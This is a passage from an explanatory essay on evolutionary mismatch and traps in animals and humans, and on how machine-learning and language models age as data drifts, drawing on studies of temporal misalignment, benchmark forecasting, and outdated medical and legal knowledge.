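I(X : e) = H_max − H(X|e).

H_max is the entropy the sequence would have if every letter were equally likely at every position, which is 2 bits per DNA letter and 4.32 bits per amino acid in a protein. H(X|e) is the entropy remaining among sequences that work in environment e. A DNA position holds 2 bits of information if only one letter works there and none if any letter works. As with a single map, Adami and Cerf note, only the average over many environments is strictly mutual information.

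Researchers estimate H(X|e) by comparing many copies of a gene. Adami uses the example of position 28 in tRNA, a molecule that helps cells translate genes into proteins. In 33 sequences from the bacterium *E. coli*, this position has the letter C in 17, T in six, A in five and G in five. Its entropy is 1.77 bits out of a possible 2, so on its own it seems to hold only 0.23 bits of information. But it pairs with position 42 when the molecule folds, and in these sequences the letter at either position always determines the letter at the other. Their joint entropy is therefore also 1.77 bits, out of a possible 4, so together they hold 2.23 bits rather than the 0.47 given by adding the separate estimates. Adami and Cerf account for such pairs in the tRNA of another bacterium and estimate that it holds 88 bits, out of a maximum of 146 for the 73 positions they consider.

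Some of this information concerns surroundings that hardly drift. Adami compared the rodent and primate versions of the homeodomain, a stretch of 57 amino acids in proteins that help lay out an animal's body. The homeodomain holds about 109 bits in rodents and 110 in primates, a difference within the statistical error, although the two groups separated about 100 million years ago. The protein's environment is the animal itself, and the inside of an embryo can remain much the same while forests and climates change.

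The amount of information in a genome depends on the environment it is measured against. In *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, Adami, Ofria and Collier (2000) put the complexity of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that causes lung disease, at slightly less than a million base pairs in the human nose and close to zero almost everywhere else, because it can't survive there. The species is actually a parasite of cattle and goats, but the argument works equally well for a cow's airways.

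Adami and colleagues also watched information accumulate in Avida, a system in which computer programs copy themselves and compete for processing time. Each of the 3,600 programs had 100 instructions, and each instruction had a 1% chance of being miscopied. Over one period of 203 generations, a new "gene" evolved and the complexity of the dominant program rose by about six instructions, to 55. Adami and colleagues argue that complexity can rise but not fall if the environment and genome length are fixed and the population is large and asexual. Mutations then act as random measurements of the environment, and selection keeps only those that help the organism, much as Maxwell's demon lets only certain molecules through its gate. If the environment changes, complexity can fall, because organisms lose genes that no longer correspond to anything in it.

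An estimate based on gene frequencies would not show this loss immediately. A new environment can make a gene useless in a day, but nearly all organisms still have the same letters at the same positions. The estimate falls only after mutations have scrambled the positions that selection no longer protects. Until then, it measures how well the gene fitted the ancestral environment.

Even in a constant environment, counting the positions that selection protects can greatly overstate the information selection has created. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, apply this count to humans. Selection protects at least 7% of the human genome, which would amount to 49 megabytes, or the text of about 80 books. They then consider a model in which the effect of each DNA letter depends on all the others. After only about 17 beneficial mutations,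 a random genome of 5 million letters reaches a state in which any single further change is harmful. Selection then protects every position, so the count gives 10 million bits, although only about one letter in 300,000 has changed.

Letters in real genomes interact less than those in the model, so the error is probably smaller, but nobody can work out its size from the count. The model shows that a letter can be essential today even though selection never put it there.

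### Why organisms do not pursue fitness

A behaviour's present effects can also differ from the effects that made it evolve. The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides argue that organisms carry out adaptations rather than pursue fitness, or success in leaving descendants. For example, ancestors who liked ripe fruit got more calories and left more children, so the taste for sweet food spread. Their descendants inherited sensors on the tongue connected to the brain's reward system, which respond to sweetness whether or not it helps a person have more children. Chocolate therefore appeals even to someone who has plenty to eat and would be healthier without it.

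Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, compares the brain to a chess program. A program whose only rule was "win" could not play, because that rule doesn't specify which move to make. Likewise, selection could not have produced a brain whose only rule was to have as many descendants as possible. It could only produce mechanisms that respond to particular things, such as sweetness, heights or a crying baby.

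One can still describe an organism as maximizing the fitness it would have if the ancestral world had continued. This is often a quick way to guess what an animal will do in familiar surroundings, but it gives little guidance in new ones unless someone also specifies the mechanism behind the behavior. For instance, a researcher who knows that calories were once scarce still has to study taste and the feeling of fullness to predict whether people will overeat sugar, fat or both when all food is cheap.

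Symons distinguishes adaptation from adaptiveness to criticize researchers who count people's children in order to test evolutionary theories of the mind. A trait is an adaptation if it spread because of what it did for its bearers in the past, and it is adaptive if it increases reproduction now. For example, even if fever helps the body fight infection, people with the highest fevers may have the fewest children because they had the worst infections. A trait can also be useful now for something other than its evolved function.

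Symons cites a study of the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, to whom outsiders had recently introduced tobacco and cannabis. About half the men and a third of the women smoked, and it badly damaged their health. To get a supply that lasted 12 hours, some walked four and a half hours to a village, worked there for two hours and walked back the same day. Symons sees no reason to expect that smoking has a hidden reproductive benefit, since selection shaped the brain's reward system before these drugs reached the forest. A researcher who assumes that behaviour serves reproduction has to look for such a benefit.

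### How a useful cue becomes a trap

An evolutionary mismatch occurs when a trait that past conditions favoured reduces survival or reproduction in present ones. Medical writers often use the term more loosely for any resulting harm to health. Biologists call a mismatch an evolutionary trap if it leads an animal to make a bad choice, and an ecological trap if that choice is about where to live or breed.

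A trap starts with a cue that used to indicate quality. A mayfly has to choose where to lay its eggs before it can see whether they hatch, so it relies on a cue that is visible at the time. As long as the cue usually accompanied water, selection favoured females that responded to it. The preference stays the same even when people introduce objects that give the same cue without the quality, or spoil the places that give it, for example by spraying pesticide on a flowery meadow. If the cue no longer has any relation to quality, following it is no better than choosing at random, and if the relation has reversed, it is worse.

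A trap can be more dangerous to a small population than to a large one. Suppose birds prefer a poor habitat that has room for 100 pairs, where each pair leaves an average of 0.5 pairs of descendants. The rest must settle in a good habitat, where each pair leaves 1.2. A population of 1,000 pairs has 900 in the good habitat and grows to 1,130 in a generation, while a population of 300 has only 200 there and shrinks to 290. Below 350 pairs, the population keeps shrinking until all the survivors fit into the poor habitat, and then it halves every generation.

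It is easier to suspect a trap than to demonstrate one. In a 2006 review, the ecologists Bruce Robertson and Richard Hutto proposed that, to demonstrate a trap, a study should show that animals prefer the bad habitat to the good one, or at least like both equally, and that they survive or reproduce less well in the bad one. They found few studies that had shown both.

### Mayflies on asphalt and beetles on bottles

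Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, studied six mayfly species at a mountain creek beside a road near Budapest. After mating, many females laid their packets of 6,000 to 9,000 eggs on the road, where all the eggs died. The road was dry, whereas some entomologists had thought that the shine of wet roads attracted mayflies.

The researchers suspected polarized light, whose waves vibrate mainly in one direction. Water reflects horizontally polarized light, and so does smooth, dark asphalt. They laid 1-by-2-metre sheets of different materials on the road and changed their positions at random. They counted how many mayflies landed in 30 seconds on a 10-centimetre square of each sheet. The table gives the totals.

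| Species and number of counts | Landings on shiny black plastic | Landings on the other surfaces |
|---|---|---|
| *Rhithrogena semicolorata*, 14 | 530 | shiny white plastic 10, aluminium foil 4 |
| *Epeorus silvicola*, 8 | 117 | shiny white plastic 2, aluminium foil 0 |
| *Rhithrogena semicolorata*, 10 | 217 | slightly shiny black cloth 38, matt white cloth 3 |
| *Epeorus silvicola*, 5 | 241 | matt black cloth 1, matt white cloth 0 |

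At the busiest moment, 166 mayflies landed on the small square of black plastic in 30 seconds, and none landed on the white plastic or the foil. Shine alone can't explain this, since the white plastic and the foil were shiny too. Darkness can't explain it either, because the matt black cloth attracted almost no mayflies. The slightly shiny black cloth, which polarized light weakly, attracted a few. The test surfaces were all the same temperature, so warmth doesn't explain the difference.

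The experiment convincingly identifies the cue, and all the eggs of a female that follows it to the road die. But the experiment compares surfaces on the road with each other and does not measure what share of females choose the road over the creek, so the effect on the population is unknown. *How can Asphalt Roads Extend the Range of In Situ Polarized Light Pollution?* (Egri, Pereszlényi and colleagues, 2017) describes how one species reaches the asphalt. The females swarm above the creek and then fly upstream, and where a road crosses the creek on a bridge, they may turn off and follow the road instead.

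This type of drift is a change in the rule from cue to outcome. Strongly polarized light from below used to mean water and now means water or asphalt. Water still looks the same, just as bacterial sepsis did when Covid became a second common cause of fever.

In a better-known case, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported in 1983 that male jewel beetles (*Julodimorpha bakewelli*) in Western Australia were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny like the females but much larger, and had small bumps near the base that reflected light much as the females' wing cases do. When Gwynne and Rentz put four bottles on open ground, two attracted beetles within half an hour. They saw six males on bottles in all, and each stayed until someone removed it.

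These field observations of a few beetles show that the mistake happens and that a male may persist in it for a long time. They include no count of how many males still found females, so they don't show that bottles reduced the population. If most males never encountered a bottle, the effect on the species may have been very small.

### The butterflies that adapted too well

Unlike mayflies, which have not adapted to asphalt, a population of Edith's checkerspot butterflies in Nevada got into trouble after it had adapted to a change. The butterflies lived at Schneider's Meadow in Carson City, where their caterpillars originally ate a small native plant, *Collinsia parviflora*. Cattle ranching then brought in a European weed, ribwort plantain.

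The plantain freed the butterflies from an old trade-off between the number of eggs a female laid and the mortality of her offspring (Singer and Parmesan 2018, *Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response to an exotic resource*). In field experiments from the 1970s, researchers controlled where the eggs went and found strong natural selection in favour of using the plantain (Singer 2011, *Butterflies fall off anthropogenic adaptive peak and meet their doom*). About 90% of the variation in the females' egg-laying preference was heritable, so the preference could evolve quickly. According to *A poison'd chalice tale*, an account from the researchers' side, the butterflies came to depend on the plantain completely.

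UT News' *Rapid Evolution Fails to Save Butterflies from Extinction in Face of Human-Induced Change* reports that ranching ended in 2005 and the population died out soon afterwards. The plantain was still in the meadow, but Cosmos' *A rancher dies, and butterflies lose the farm* explains that tall grasses grew over it once the cattle had gone. The caterpillars, which need warmth, were now in the shade and among more predators. Searches between 2008 and 2012 found no butterflies.

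The native plant was still there, and Singer and Parmesan report that checkerspots that fed only on *Collinsia* recolonized the meadow in 2013 and 2014. This is unusually good evidence that the preference caused the extinction, because butterflies with the older preference could live at the same site without ranching. The comparison isn't perfect, since the newcomers arrived several years later and might have differed in other ways. But Singer and Parmesan predicted the extinction in 1993, 12 years before ranching stopped, so they did not invent the explanation afterwards.

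The butterflies' preference was up to date in 2005, because selection had fitted it to conditions on the ranch. Those conditions depended on how one family used its land, and in adapting to them the population had lost the preference that would have worked without the cattle. A population that had adapted more slowly, or had kept some females that laid on *Collinsia*, might have survived. Like the mixture of seeds in the bet-hedging plants, mixed preferences would have slowed the population's growth while the ranch lasted but reduced the risk of extinction when it ended.

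The researchers mention six independent changes of diet in this species over 50 years, and this is only one of them. This case therefore shows that adaptation can create a trap, but not how often it does.

### Sugar, fat and the human diet

Food is the most popular example of human mismatch. On the usual account, many people eat more than is good for them because they inherited a taste for sugar and fat, which shops now sell cheaply all year round. Symons suggests that fast food, which is high in sugar, salt and fat, may reveal more about human appetite than the meals of hunter-gatherers do.

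The best evidence that modern food makes people overeat is a 2019 experiment by Kevin Hall and colleagues. Twenty adults stayed in a clinic for four weeks and could eat as much as they liked. They were given ultra-processed food, such as packaged snacks and ready meals, for two weeks and unprocessed food for the other two. The two diets offered the same amounts of calories, sugar, fat, salt and fibre. Participants ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kilograms, while they lost 0.9 kilograms on the unprocessed diet.

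This result supports the idea that human appetite misfires on new kinds of food, but a taste for sugar and fat can't be the whole explanation, because the offered meals were matched for both. Texture, eating speed or something else about processed food must have mattered. The trial also lasted only weeks and didn't test how the appetite evolved.

In 2012, Herman Pontzer and colleagues tested another version of this explanation, that people have become heavier because they are less active. They measured how much energy the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, use in a day. The Hadza walked much more than people in Western countries but, after adjusting for body size, used about the same amount of energy. If that holds for other hunter-gatherers, a fall in total energy use is unlikely to be the main reason for the weight gain, though a sedentary life may still be bad for the heart.

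Harm to health is also different from a loss of fitness. Heart disease and type 2 diabetes mostly affect people who have finished having children. Sugar may therefore shorten many lives without much reducing the number of descendants, in which case the taste for it is a mismatch only in the looser, medical sense. This distinction affects whether we should expect selection to remove the taste.

### How much is known about the ancestral environment?

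Critics object that no single ancestral environment existed. People lived on coasts, in deserts and in the Arctic, and the climate changed repeatedly. Some groups ate almost nothing but meat and fish, while others ate large amounts of roots or, like the Hadza, honey. Surviving bones and stone tools reveal little about what people felt or how they chose partners. A description of "the" Stone Age way of life is therefore partly guesswork.

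Symons describes the environment to which a species is adapted as a set of conditions, rather than as one place or period. Each adaptation evolved in response to particular conditions that stayed within some range for a long time, and an environment is new if at least one of those conditions has moved outside its old range. Two kinds of monkey in the same trees can have different ancestral environments because they responded to different conditions. Most conditions that matter for human development, such as gravity and the temperature of the womb, are still within their old range.

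This answer works well for narrow claims. Ancient diets varied, but no group had unlimited refined sugar all year round, so we can call that condition new without knowing what a typical Stone Age meal contained. The answer does not support the idea of a "natural" human diet with a fixed share of meat. It can also become circular if a researcher infers the ancient conditions from a trait and then uses those conditions to explain the trait. Avoiding this requires separate evidence about the past, such as plant remains at old campsites or chemical traces of diet in bones.

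Human evolution also continued after the Stone Age. Most mammals lose the ability to digest milk sugar after weaning, and so do about two thirds of people. The rest continue to make the enzyme lactase as adults, a trait called lactase persistence, because of mutations that spread within roughly the last 10,000 years, after people began to keep cattle, goats and camels. Richard Evershed and colleagues (2022) compared traces of milk fat in ancient European pots with DNA from ancient skeletons and found that people had used milk for thousands of years before lactase persistence became common, around 1000 BC. They propose that milk did little harm to adults without the trait in ordinary times and that selection acted mainly during famines and epidemics, when diarrhoea from undigested milk sugar could kill.

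Symons would expect simple traits to change faster than complex ones. He cites Tooby and Cosmides's argument that a complex mechanism needs many genes that work together. Sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation, so if people differed greatly in these genes, few children would inherit a complete set. Lactase persistence is a simpler change, since it only keeps an existing enzyme switched on. The argument makes it unlikely that some populations have evolved a new mental faculty since farming began. It applies much less to the strength of an existing taste, which small changes in many genes could raise or lower without disrupting the mechanism behind it.

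The objection is therefore stronger for some foods than for others. Farmers have eaten grain for up to 400 generations, so some adaptation to it is plausible. Sugar has been cheap in Europe for only about eight generations, which leaves little time for selection, particularly if most of the harm comes late in life.

### Telling mismatch from other explanations

Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained in 1979 that biologists too readily accepted any plausible story about what a trait had evolved to do. The idea of mismatch makes such stories even easier to defend. A researcher can call a behaviour an adaptation whether it helps or harms its bearers today, because any harm can be attributed to a change in conditions since the behaviour evolved. No observation counts against the claim unless the researcher specifies in advance which conditions matter.

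The fact that many people are overweight fits two evolutionary explanations, only one of which describes a mismatch. In 1962 the geneticist James Neel proposed that famines had favoured "thrifty" genes, which help the body store fat and now cause diabetes. The biologist John Speakman later replied that if famines had selected so strongly for these genes, nearly everyone would have them. Yet many people stay thin even when food is plentiful. He suggested that predators once kept our ancestors from getting too heavy to escape. When early humans became able to defend themselves, selection against fatness weakened and the genes for it varied by chance. Neel's theory describes a mismatch because it claims that selection favoured the genes that now do harm, whereas Speakman's implies that they were never useful.

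Symons accepts that vague hypotheses are useless, and he asks researchers to describe a mechanism precisely enough to test. One of his examples is the biologist Margie Profet's proposal that nausea in early pregnancy protects the embryo by putting the mother off foods that contain toxins. A few cultures reportedly have no pregnancy sickness, and almost all of them live mainly on maize. Symons mentions that such a diet might suppress the nausea by causing a lack of the vitamin niacin. This explanation could be an excuse for evidence that doesn't fit, but it can be tested, because if it is right, extra niacin should make the nausea more common in those cultures.

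With animals, researchers can change only the cue, as Kriska and colleagues did with their sheets. They can also compare animals with the old and the new preference in the same place, as happened by chance at Schneider's Meadow. Researchers can't do either with human evolution, but they can compare people of similar ancestry who live in very different conditions. In 2006, Leslie Schulz and colleagues found type 2 diabetes in 38% of adult Pima Indians in Arizona, but in only 7% of those in a remote part of Mexico, who did more physical work and ate a more traditional diet.

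Such a large difference shows that living conditions matter a great deal, but not that Pima bodies were specially fitted to the old conditions. Too much food and too little exercise might harm any human body. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to compare the effects of particular genetic variants in each setting. In a 2023 review, Amanda Lea and colleagues recommend doing this in groups that are now moving from herding, farming or foraging to city life, while some of their members still live in the old way.

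The rival theories of obesity predict different results from such a comparison. If Neel was right, some variants that raise the risk of diabetes in the city should help people survive or have children where food is scarce, and the surrounding DNA should show signs of past selection. If Speakman was right, the variants should bring no such benefit, and their frequencies should look like the result of chance. A disease that is common in cities only because people there live longer should be equally common among people of the same age in the countryside.

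## How quickly machine-learning models go out of date

Researchers can train the same kind of model on data from different years, test each model on data from every year, and measure how its score changes as the gap between training and test years grows. This gives a rate of decline, although a score can fall for more than one reason. No such experiment is possible with humans, since it would require raising a second population in the ancestral environment.

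### Separating age from harder data

A model from 2015 that does badly in 2020 may have gone out of date, or the data of 2020 may be harder for every model. To separate the two, researchers fix the test period and compare the old model with another of the same design that they trained on the test period itself. If S(s, t) is the score of a model trained on period s and tested on period t, then

ageing = S(t, t) − S(s, t).

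*Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (Luu, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) compares models trained on older and newer data on eight tasks. In one of them, GPT-2, a language model from 2019, learned to identify a politician's party, Republican or Democratic, from a single tweet. After training on tweets from 2015, it had an F1 score (a measure from 0 to 100 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms) of 91.4 on other tweets from that year, but only 48.4 on tweets from 2020. A model trained on tweets from 2020 reached 78.0 on that year's tweets. Of the 43 points that the old model lost, 29.6 therefore reflect its age, and the other 13.4 reflect the greater difficulty of the 2020 tweets.

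By 2020 the old model did no better than random guessing, which gives an F1 score of about 49 when one party's tweets outnumber the other's by two to one. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. The reversal is a label shift, but the relationship between a tweet's wording and its party probably changed too. Barack Obama was president in 2015 and Donald Trump in 2020, so an attack on the president would have suggested a different party in each year.

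If the score is log loss, where lower is better, the newer model's loss is subtracted from the older model's. Each loss is the entropy of the test period plus a penalty for the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the true ones. The entropy cancels, leaving exactly the difference between the two penalties. The newer model's penalty is not zero, because no finite training set reveals the exact probabilities. The difference therefore measures how much worse the old model is than a realistic replacement, which is usually what its user wants to know.

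The comparison can still mislead if the two models were trained on different amounts of data, because the one with more will score higher whatever its age. It can also mislead if the newer model was trained on the test examples or near copies of them. Its score will then be too high, and the old model will look more outdated than it is. This is a real risk with web text, which contains many copies of the same page.

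### The first studies of language models

*Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou et al., 2021) compared a language model trained only on text from before the test period with a control model trained on the same amount of text, including documents from the test period. On one collection of news, the outdated model's perplexity was about 16% higher than the control's. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the log loss in bits, so the outdated model's log loss was about 0.21 bits higher per word or word fragment. The gap widened as the test documents got newer, and using a larger model did not remove it.

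A language model's loss on running text is a poor guide to how well it does a particular job, so Luu and colleagues measured performance on specific tasks in more than 500 experiments. For each task they divided the data into periods, trained models on each period separately with equal amounts of data, and repeated every run with five random seeds. They then fitted a straight line to the drops in performance over time and took its slope as the rate of ageing. The table gives the rate for six of the eight tasks.

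| Task | Points lost per year of mismatch |
|---|---|
| Name the party of the politician who wrote a tweet | 7.72 |
| Name the outlet that published an article | 5.46 |
| Summarize a news article | 1.38 |
| Identify how an article frames its subject | 0.98 |
| Classify a name in a tweet as a person, place or organization | 0.96 |
| Predict the stars in a Yelp review from its text | 0.26 |

The fastest rate is about thirty times the slowest, and two tasks that both use tweets differ by a factor of eight, so no single rate describes how language models age in general. Praise for a restaurant changes little from year to year, while the subjects politicians fight over change with the news. In the outlet task, Luu and colleagues kept the three publishers equally common in every period, so changing base rates can't explain the decline there.

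Small rates can matter too. In summarization, where the score measures overlap with a human summary, the three best systems on the public leaderboard at the time were within one point of each other. A year of mismatch lowered the score by more than the difference between them.

The experiments also show that the system's labelled examples were the main part that had gone out of date. GPT-2 was given extra training on unlabelled tweets from 2020 before it learned the party task from labelled tweets of 2015. This raised its score on 2020 tweets only from 48.4 to 50.8.

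### Can a model age without drift?

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, studied simpler models that predict numbers. They tested penalized linear regression, random forests, gradient boosting and neural networks on 32 datasets. The models forecast the next day's weather in Basel, delays at 15 American airports, patients' waiting times at four outpatient facilities, and the closing prices of 11 shares. The researchers simulated 20,000 deployments, each time training a model on one year of data and testing it on a later period, with the start date and the model's age chosen at random. They measured decline as the ratio of the model's squared error at that age to its squared error when new.

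Performance declined with age in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. Some models got worse gradually, while others stayed accurate for a year or more and then failed quickly. In some cases, the typical error hardly changed but the spread between good and bad forecasts grew.

Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is distinct from drift, which can trigger it but not fully explain it. Many models declined even though the study had excluded datasets with abrupt changes in the quantity to be predicted. On one dataset, a neural network broke down after a year while a linear regression stayed accurate. They also argue that random start dates minimize the influence of drift.

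The expected error of a fixed model depends only on the model and the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, so it can't change unless that distribution does. If a fixed model gets steadily worse, that is evidence that the distribution has changed, unless the model's first test was too easy, for example because the test data overlapped with the training data.

Screening for abrupt changes in the target does not rule out gradual concept shift. Suppose the outcome is

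y = x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ + noise,

where x₁ and x₂ are independent Gaussian inputs with variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.25. The angle θ starts at zero and grows by 30 degrees a year. However far θ turns, the inputs keep the same distribution and y keeps a variance of 1.25, so a plot of any of them would look perfectly stable. A model that has learned the rule at the start predicts y from x₁ alone, and its squared error is

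0.25 + 2 − 2 cos θ.

After six months the error is 1.3 times its original value, after one year 2.1 times and after two years 5 times. By then the model is no better than always forecasting the average of y, and after that it is worse. The rule changes at a constant speed, but the error seems almost flat at first and then climbs steeply. A model can therefore break down suddenly after a long period of good performance without any sudden change in the world.

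The study's own data contain signs of such shifts. When the researchers refitted a linear model of waiting times on successive three-month windows, the weights on patients' age and gender changed in size and even in sign. A changing rule is an obvious possible explanation, though chance and correlated inputs can also make weights unstable.

Random start dates don't remove drift, because if the world changes steadily, a two-year-old model is two years behind no matter when it was trained. Older models are also tested on later data, on average, so a long-term trend towards harder data will look like ageing. Vela and colleagues compared each model only with its own earlier error, not with a model trained on the test period, so their 91% may include some models whose error rose because the data became harder.

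Models fitted to the same data can go out of date at different rates because they extrapolate differently. A random forest predicts averages of outcomes in its training data, so it can't forecast a share price above the highest one there. A linear regression that predicts tomorrow's price will be close to today's keeps working when the price rises above that range. The inputs have drifted equally for both models, but only the forest's rule fails, just as the straight line fitted to y = x² failed outside its original range.

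An engineer cannot tell from the amount of drift in the data how much a particular model's accuracy will fall. Vela and colleagues found models that stayed accurate for years while the data drifted noticeably. They also found errors that rose and fell with the seasons, and a network trained on three months of weather had higher peaks of error than one trained on a full year. When errors are seasonal, a model's age is a poor guide to its quality, because it may be more accurate at twelve months than at six.

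### Language models trained on a single year

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) applies the comparison with a fresh model to the kind of text used to train today's language models. It uses three large collections of web pages from the public archive Common Crawl. All three start in 2013, and their end dates range from 2022 to 2025.

The text itself had changed a great deal. Documents became longer but easier to compress, and their mix of subjects and parts of speech moved further from that of 2013 almost every year. The average of numerical summaries of the documents' meaning also moved over the years, by about the distance between two of the collections in 2013.

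Some of this drift comes from changes in which pages the archive collects. In 2017 Common Crawl began to include pages within two links of the web's most popular sites, and the number of distinct sites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. A model trained on the 2016 crawl may therefore do badly on the 2018 crawl even where people's writing had hardly changed. More recently, AI-written text may have added to the drift. An automatic detector showed no trend in such text until ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and a sharp rise afterwards, but most of the other trends began well before the release.

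For each year of each collection, Thomas and colleagues trained a new model on about 8.2 billion tokens (words and word fragments). Each model had 411 million parameters, which is small by current standards. They tested every model on every year and subtracted from its loss the loss of the model trained on the test year. In all three collections, this excess loss was smallest for neighbouring years and grew smoothly with distance in time, with no particular age at which a model became obsolete.

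The loss also grew faster when models were tested on later text than on earlier text. A 2015 model did worse on 2020 text than a 2020 model did on 2015 text, each compared with the model from the same year as the text. Thomas and colleagues attribute this to the one-way direction of time, which restates the finding more than it explains it.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence may explain why old models do worse on new text than new models do on old text. Suppose a new word makes up one in a thousand words of current text, while the old model gives it a probability of one in a million. The word then adds about 0.0085 bits per word to the old model's loss. A new model that expects the word in old text, where it hardly ever occurs, loses only 0.0014 bits per word, about a sixth as much. Words that die out have the opposite effect, but people go on writing about the past, so old names and topics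 probably disappear more slowly than new ones arrive. The crawls add to the imbalance, because a crawl from 2020 also collects pages written years earlier, while a crawl from 2015 can't contain pages from 2020.

Models do not always do worse on later data than on earlier data. In the party task, the model trained on 2020 tweets scored 45.8 on tweets from 2015, 45.6 points below the model trained on 2015 tweets. On 2020 tweets, the 2015 model was only 29.6 points below the 2020 model.

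These experiments measure how well small models predict the next token. They are the cleanest measurements so far of how language models age, because they vary only the year and keep the design, the amount of training and the test the same. But a commercial model learns from many years of text at once, which should reduce the effect, and loss on web pages doesn't translate directly into wrong answers.

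### How long a test score stays valid

Companies usually choose a model by its score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. Thomas and colleagues also examined how quickly those scores go out of date. They tested 13 openly available models, plus versions of six of them that reason at length before answering, for a total of 19 systems. They used 12 date-stamped datasets, with tasks such as classifying patents, matching court opinions to the cases they cite and naming the cause of a software vulnerability.

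The questions were grouped by date, and each model's scores on older questions were used to forecast its score on the next period's. The forecasts got steadily worse as the scores they were based on got older, and the largest errors grew fastest. The usual practice of averaging scores over all dates gave poor forecasts. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Basis of the forecast | Error for the next year | Error for the next month |
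|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Latest score only | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Chronos-2, a forecasting model | 1.9 | 1.3 |

An error of three points is small, and the average over past years is good enough for many purposes, but the error matters more when two models are close. On a task of sorting scientific papers by title, Llama-3.1-70B always had the best average over past years, although the reasoning version of Qwen3-32B did best in 10 of the 11 forecast years. Across all the tasks, forecasts based on the latest year or on Chronos-2 roughly halved the number of choices that fell more than two points short of the best model.

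More recent scores do not always lead to a better choice of model. Last month's score predicted the next month's more accurately than the long-run average did, but choosing by it identified the best model less often. Most of its advantage in accuracy came from changes that raised or lowered every score together, which do not affect the models' ranking.

The decline was much steeper on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems that its makers keep extending. When the researchers combined the scores of 28 models into 20 families of related models, forecasting a month's result from the previous month's gave an average error of 8.2 points, compared with 18.7 points when they used the result from a year before. Recent scores remained much better predictors than the average when the researchers used only problems from after each model's cutoff, the date at which its training data end,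 which suggests that memorizing solutions published before then does not fully explain the decline.

None of these forecasting tests measures model ageing as defined above. The model stays the same and only the questions change. Most of the questions are older than the models, so changes in the world after training can't explain a poor score on them. Scores may change because the questions get harder or because the web covers some years better than others. The test result is what goes out of date, since it is itself a simple model fitted to past questions that predicts the same score on new ones.

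### Medical guidelines and amended laws

In medicine and law, correct answers change on recorded dates. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, collected successive versions of clinical guidelines, had language models identify the differences, and generated 721 multiple-choice questions from them. Each question offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15% of the time.

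When the researchers sorted the questions by the year of the current guideline, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line from older guidelines to newer ones, with no sharp drop at the models' training cutoffs. Guan and colleagues suggest that recent guidelines appear less often in the training text because other writers have had less time to cite and repeat them. If so, a model is already partly out of date when its training ends, and its knowledge is less current than its official cutoff implies.

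Guan and colleagues did not compare the models with one trained on the test period, which would be hard to do here. Newer guidelines may be more detailed or deal with less familiar drugs, which would lower any model's scores. When the question asked for the recommendation in an earlier version of a guideline, accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its level for current recommendations. This result fits the explanation based on citations less well, because older text has had longer to accumulate them, so time alone can't explain what the models learned. Guan and colleagues suspect that training on later versions overwrites the earlier ones.

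Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, wrote 115 questions about German statutory provisions that lawmakers changed after 1 November 2024, later than the training data of the two models they tested. In one question, a tenant emails an objection to the termination of a lease. Until the end of 2024 the law required a signed letter, but since January 2025 an email has been enough.

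Without outside help, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome in 40% of cases and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 24%. Random guessing might have done better, since many of the questions have only two possible outcomes. The models did badly because they usually applied the old rule with confidence, and the researchers had picked cases in which the old rule gives the wrong result. When a search system supplied the text in force on the relevant date, the models were right 83 to 87% of the time. The errors therefore came mainly from outdated information and much less from poor legal reasoning.

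The two studies can be reconciled, because a model that fails sharply on each changed rule declines only gradually on average if few rules change at a time. Suppose lawmakers amend 2% of the relevant provisions each year, and a model answers 90% of questions correctly where the law is unchanged but 30% where it has changed. Its overall accuracy then falls by only 1.2 points a year.

This explanation is incomplete, because the medical questions also concern recommendations that had changed. There may be no sharp drop on those questions because guideline committees often adopt treatments after trials have supported them, so the evidence may have been in a model's training data even though the guideline appeared after its cutoff. An amendment to the form of a tenant's letter is harder to predict from earlier text.

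Memorisation, as well as drift, can cause a sharp drop at the cutoff. Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, gave AI agents crashes of the Linux kernel to repair. The agents' repairs matched the developers' own up to 25% more often for bugs that developers had fixed before the language model's cutoff. The kernel changes quickly, so some of the gap may be due to ageing. But the earlier repairs were public when the model was trained, so it could have memorised them. This is more likely because the measure counts only repairs with the same structure and logic as the original. If the model did memorise them, the score before the cutoff was inflated, and the score after it reflects the ability the agent had all along.

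### What old text is worth

Ageing can also be expressed as a loss in the value of training data. Ehsan Valavi and colleagues, in *Time and the Value of Data* (2022), measured how well models predicted the next word after training on text of different ages. They estimate that 100 megabytes of seven-year-old text is worth as much as 50 megabytes of current text. If the value falls by the same proportion each year, the annual loss is about 9%.

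When data loses half its value, a model trained on it loses less than half its accuracy, because each additional megabyte helps less than the one before. Suppose the part of a model's loss that more data can remove is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.1. Halving the data then increases that part by only 7%. A company with plenty of seven-year-old text may therefore find that the text's age makes little difference to its model.

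The exchange rate also depends on how much text there is. More old text reduces sampling errors but not the mismatch, so the mismatch accounts for a larger share of the model's remaining error as the collection grows. In the example above, a mismatch that halves the value of 100 megabytes reduces the value of 100 gigabytes by about three quarters. Valavi and colleagues similarly conclude that, for businesses, a limited amount of recent data can be worth more than an unlimited supply of old data.

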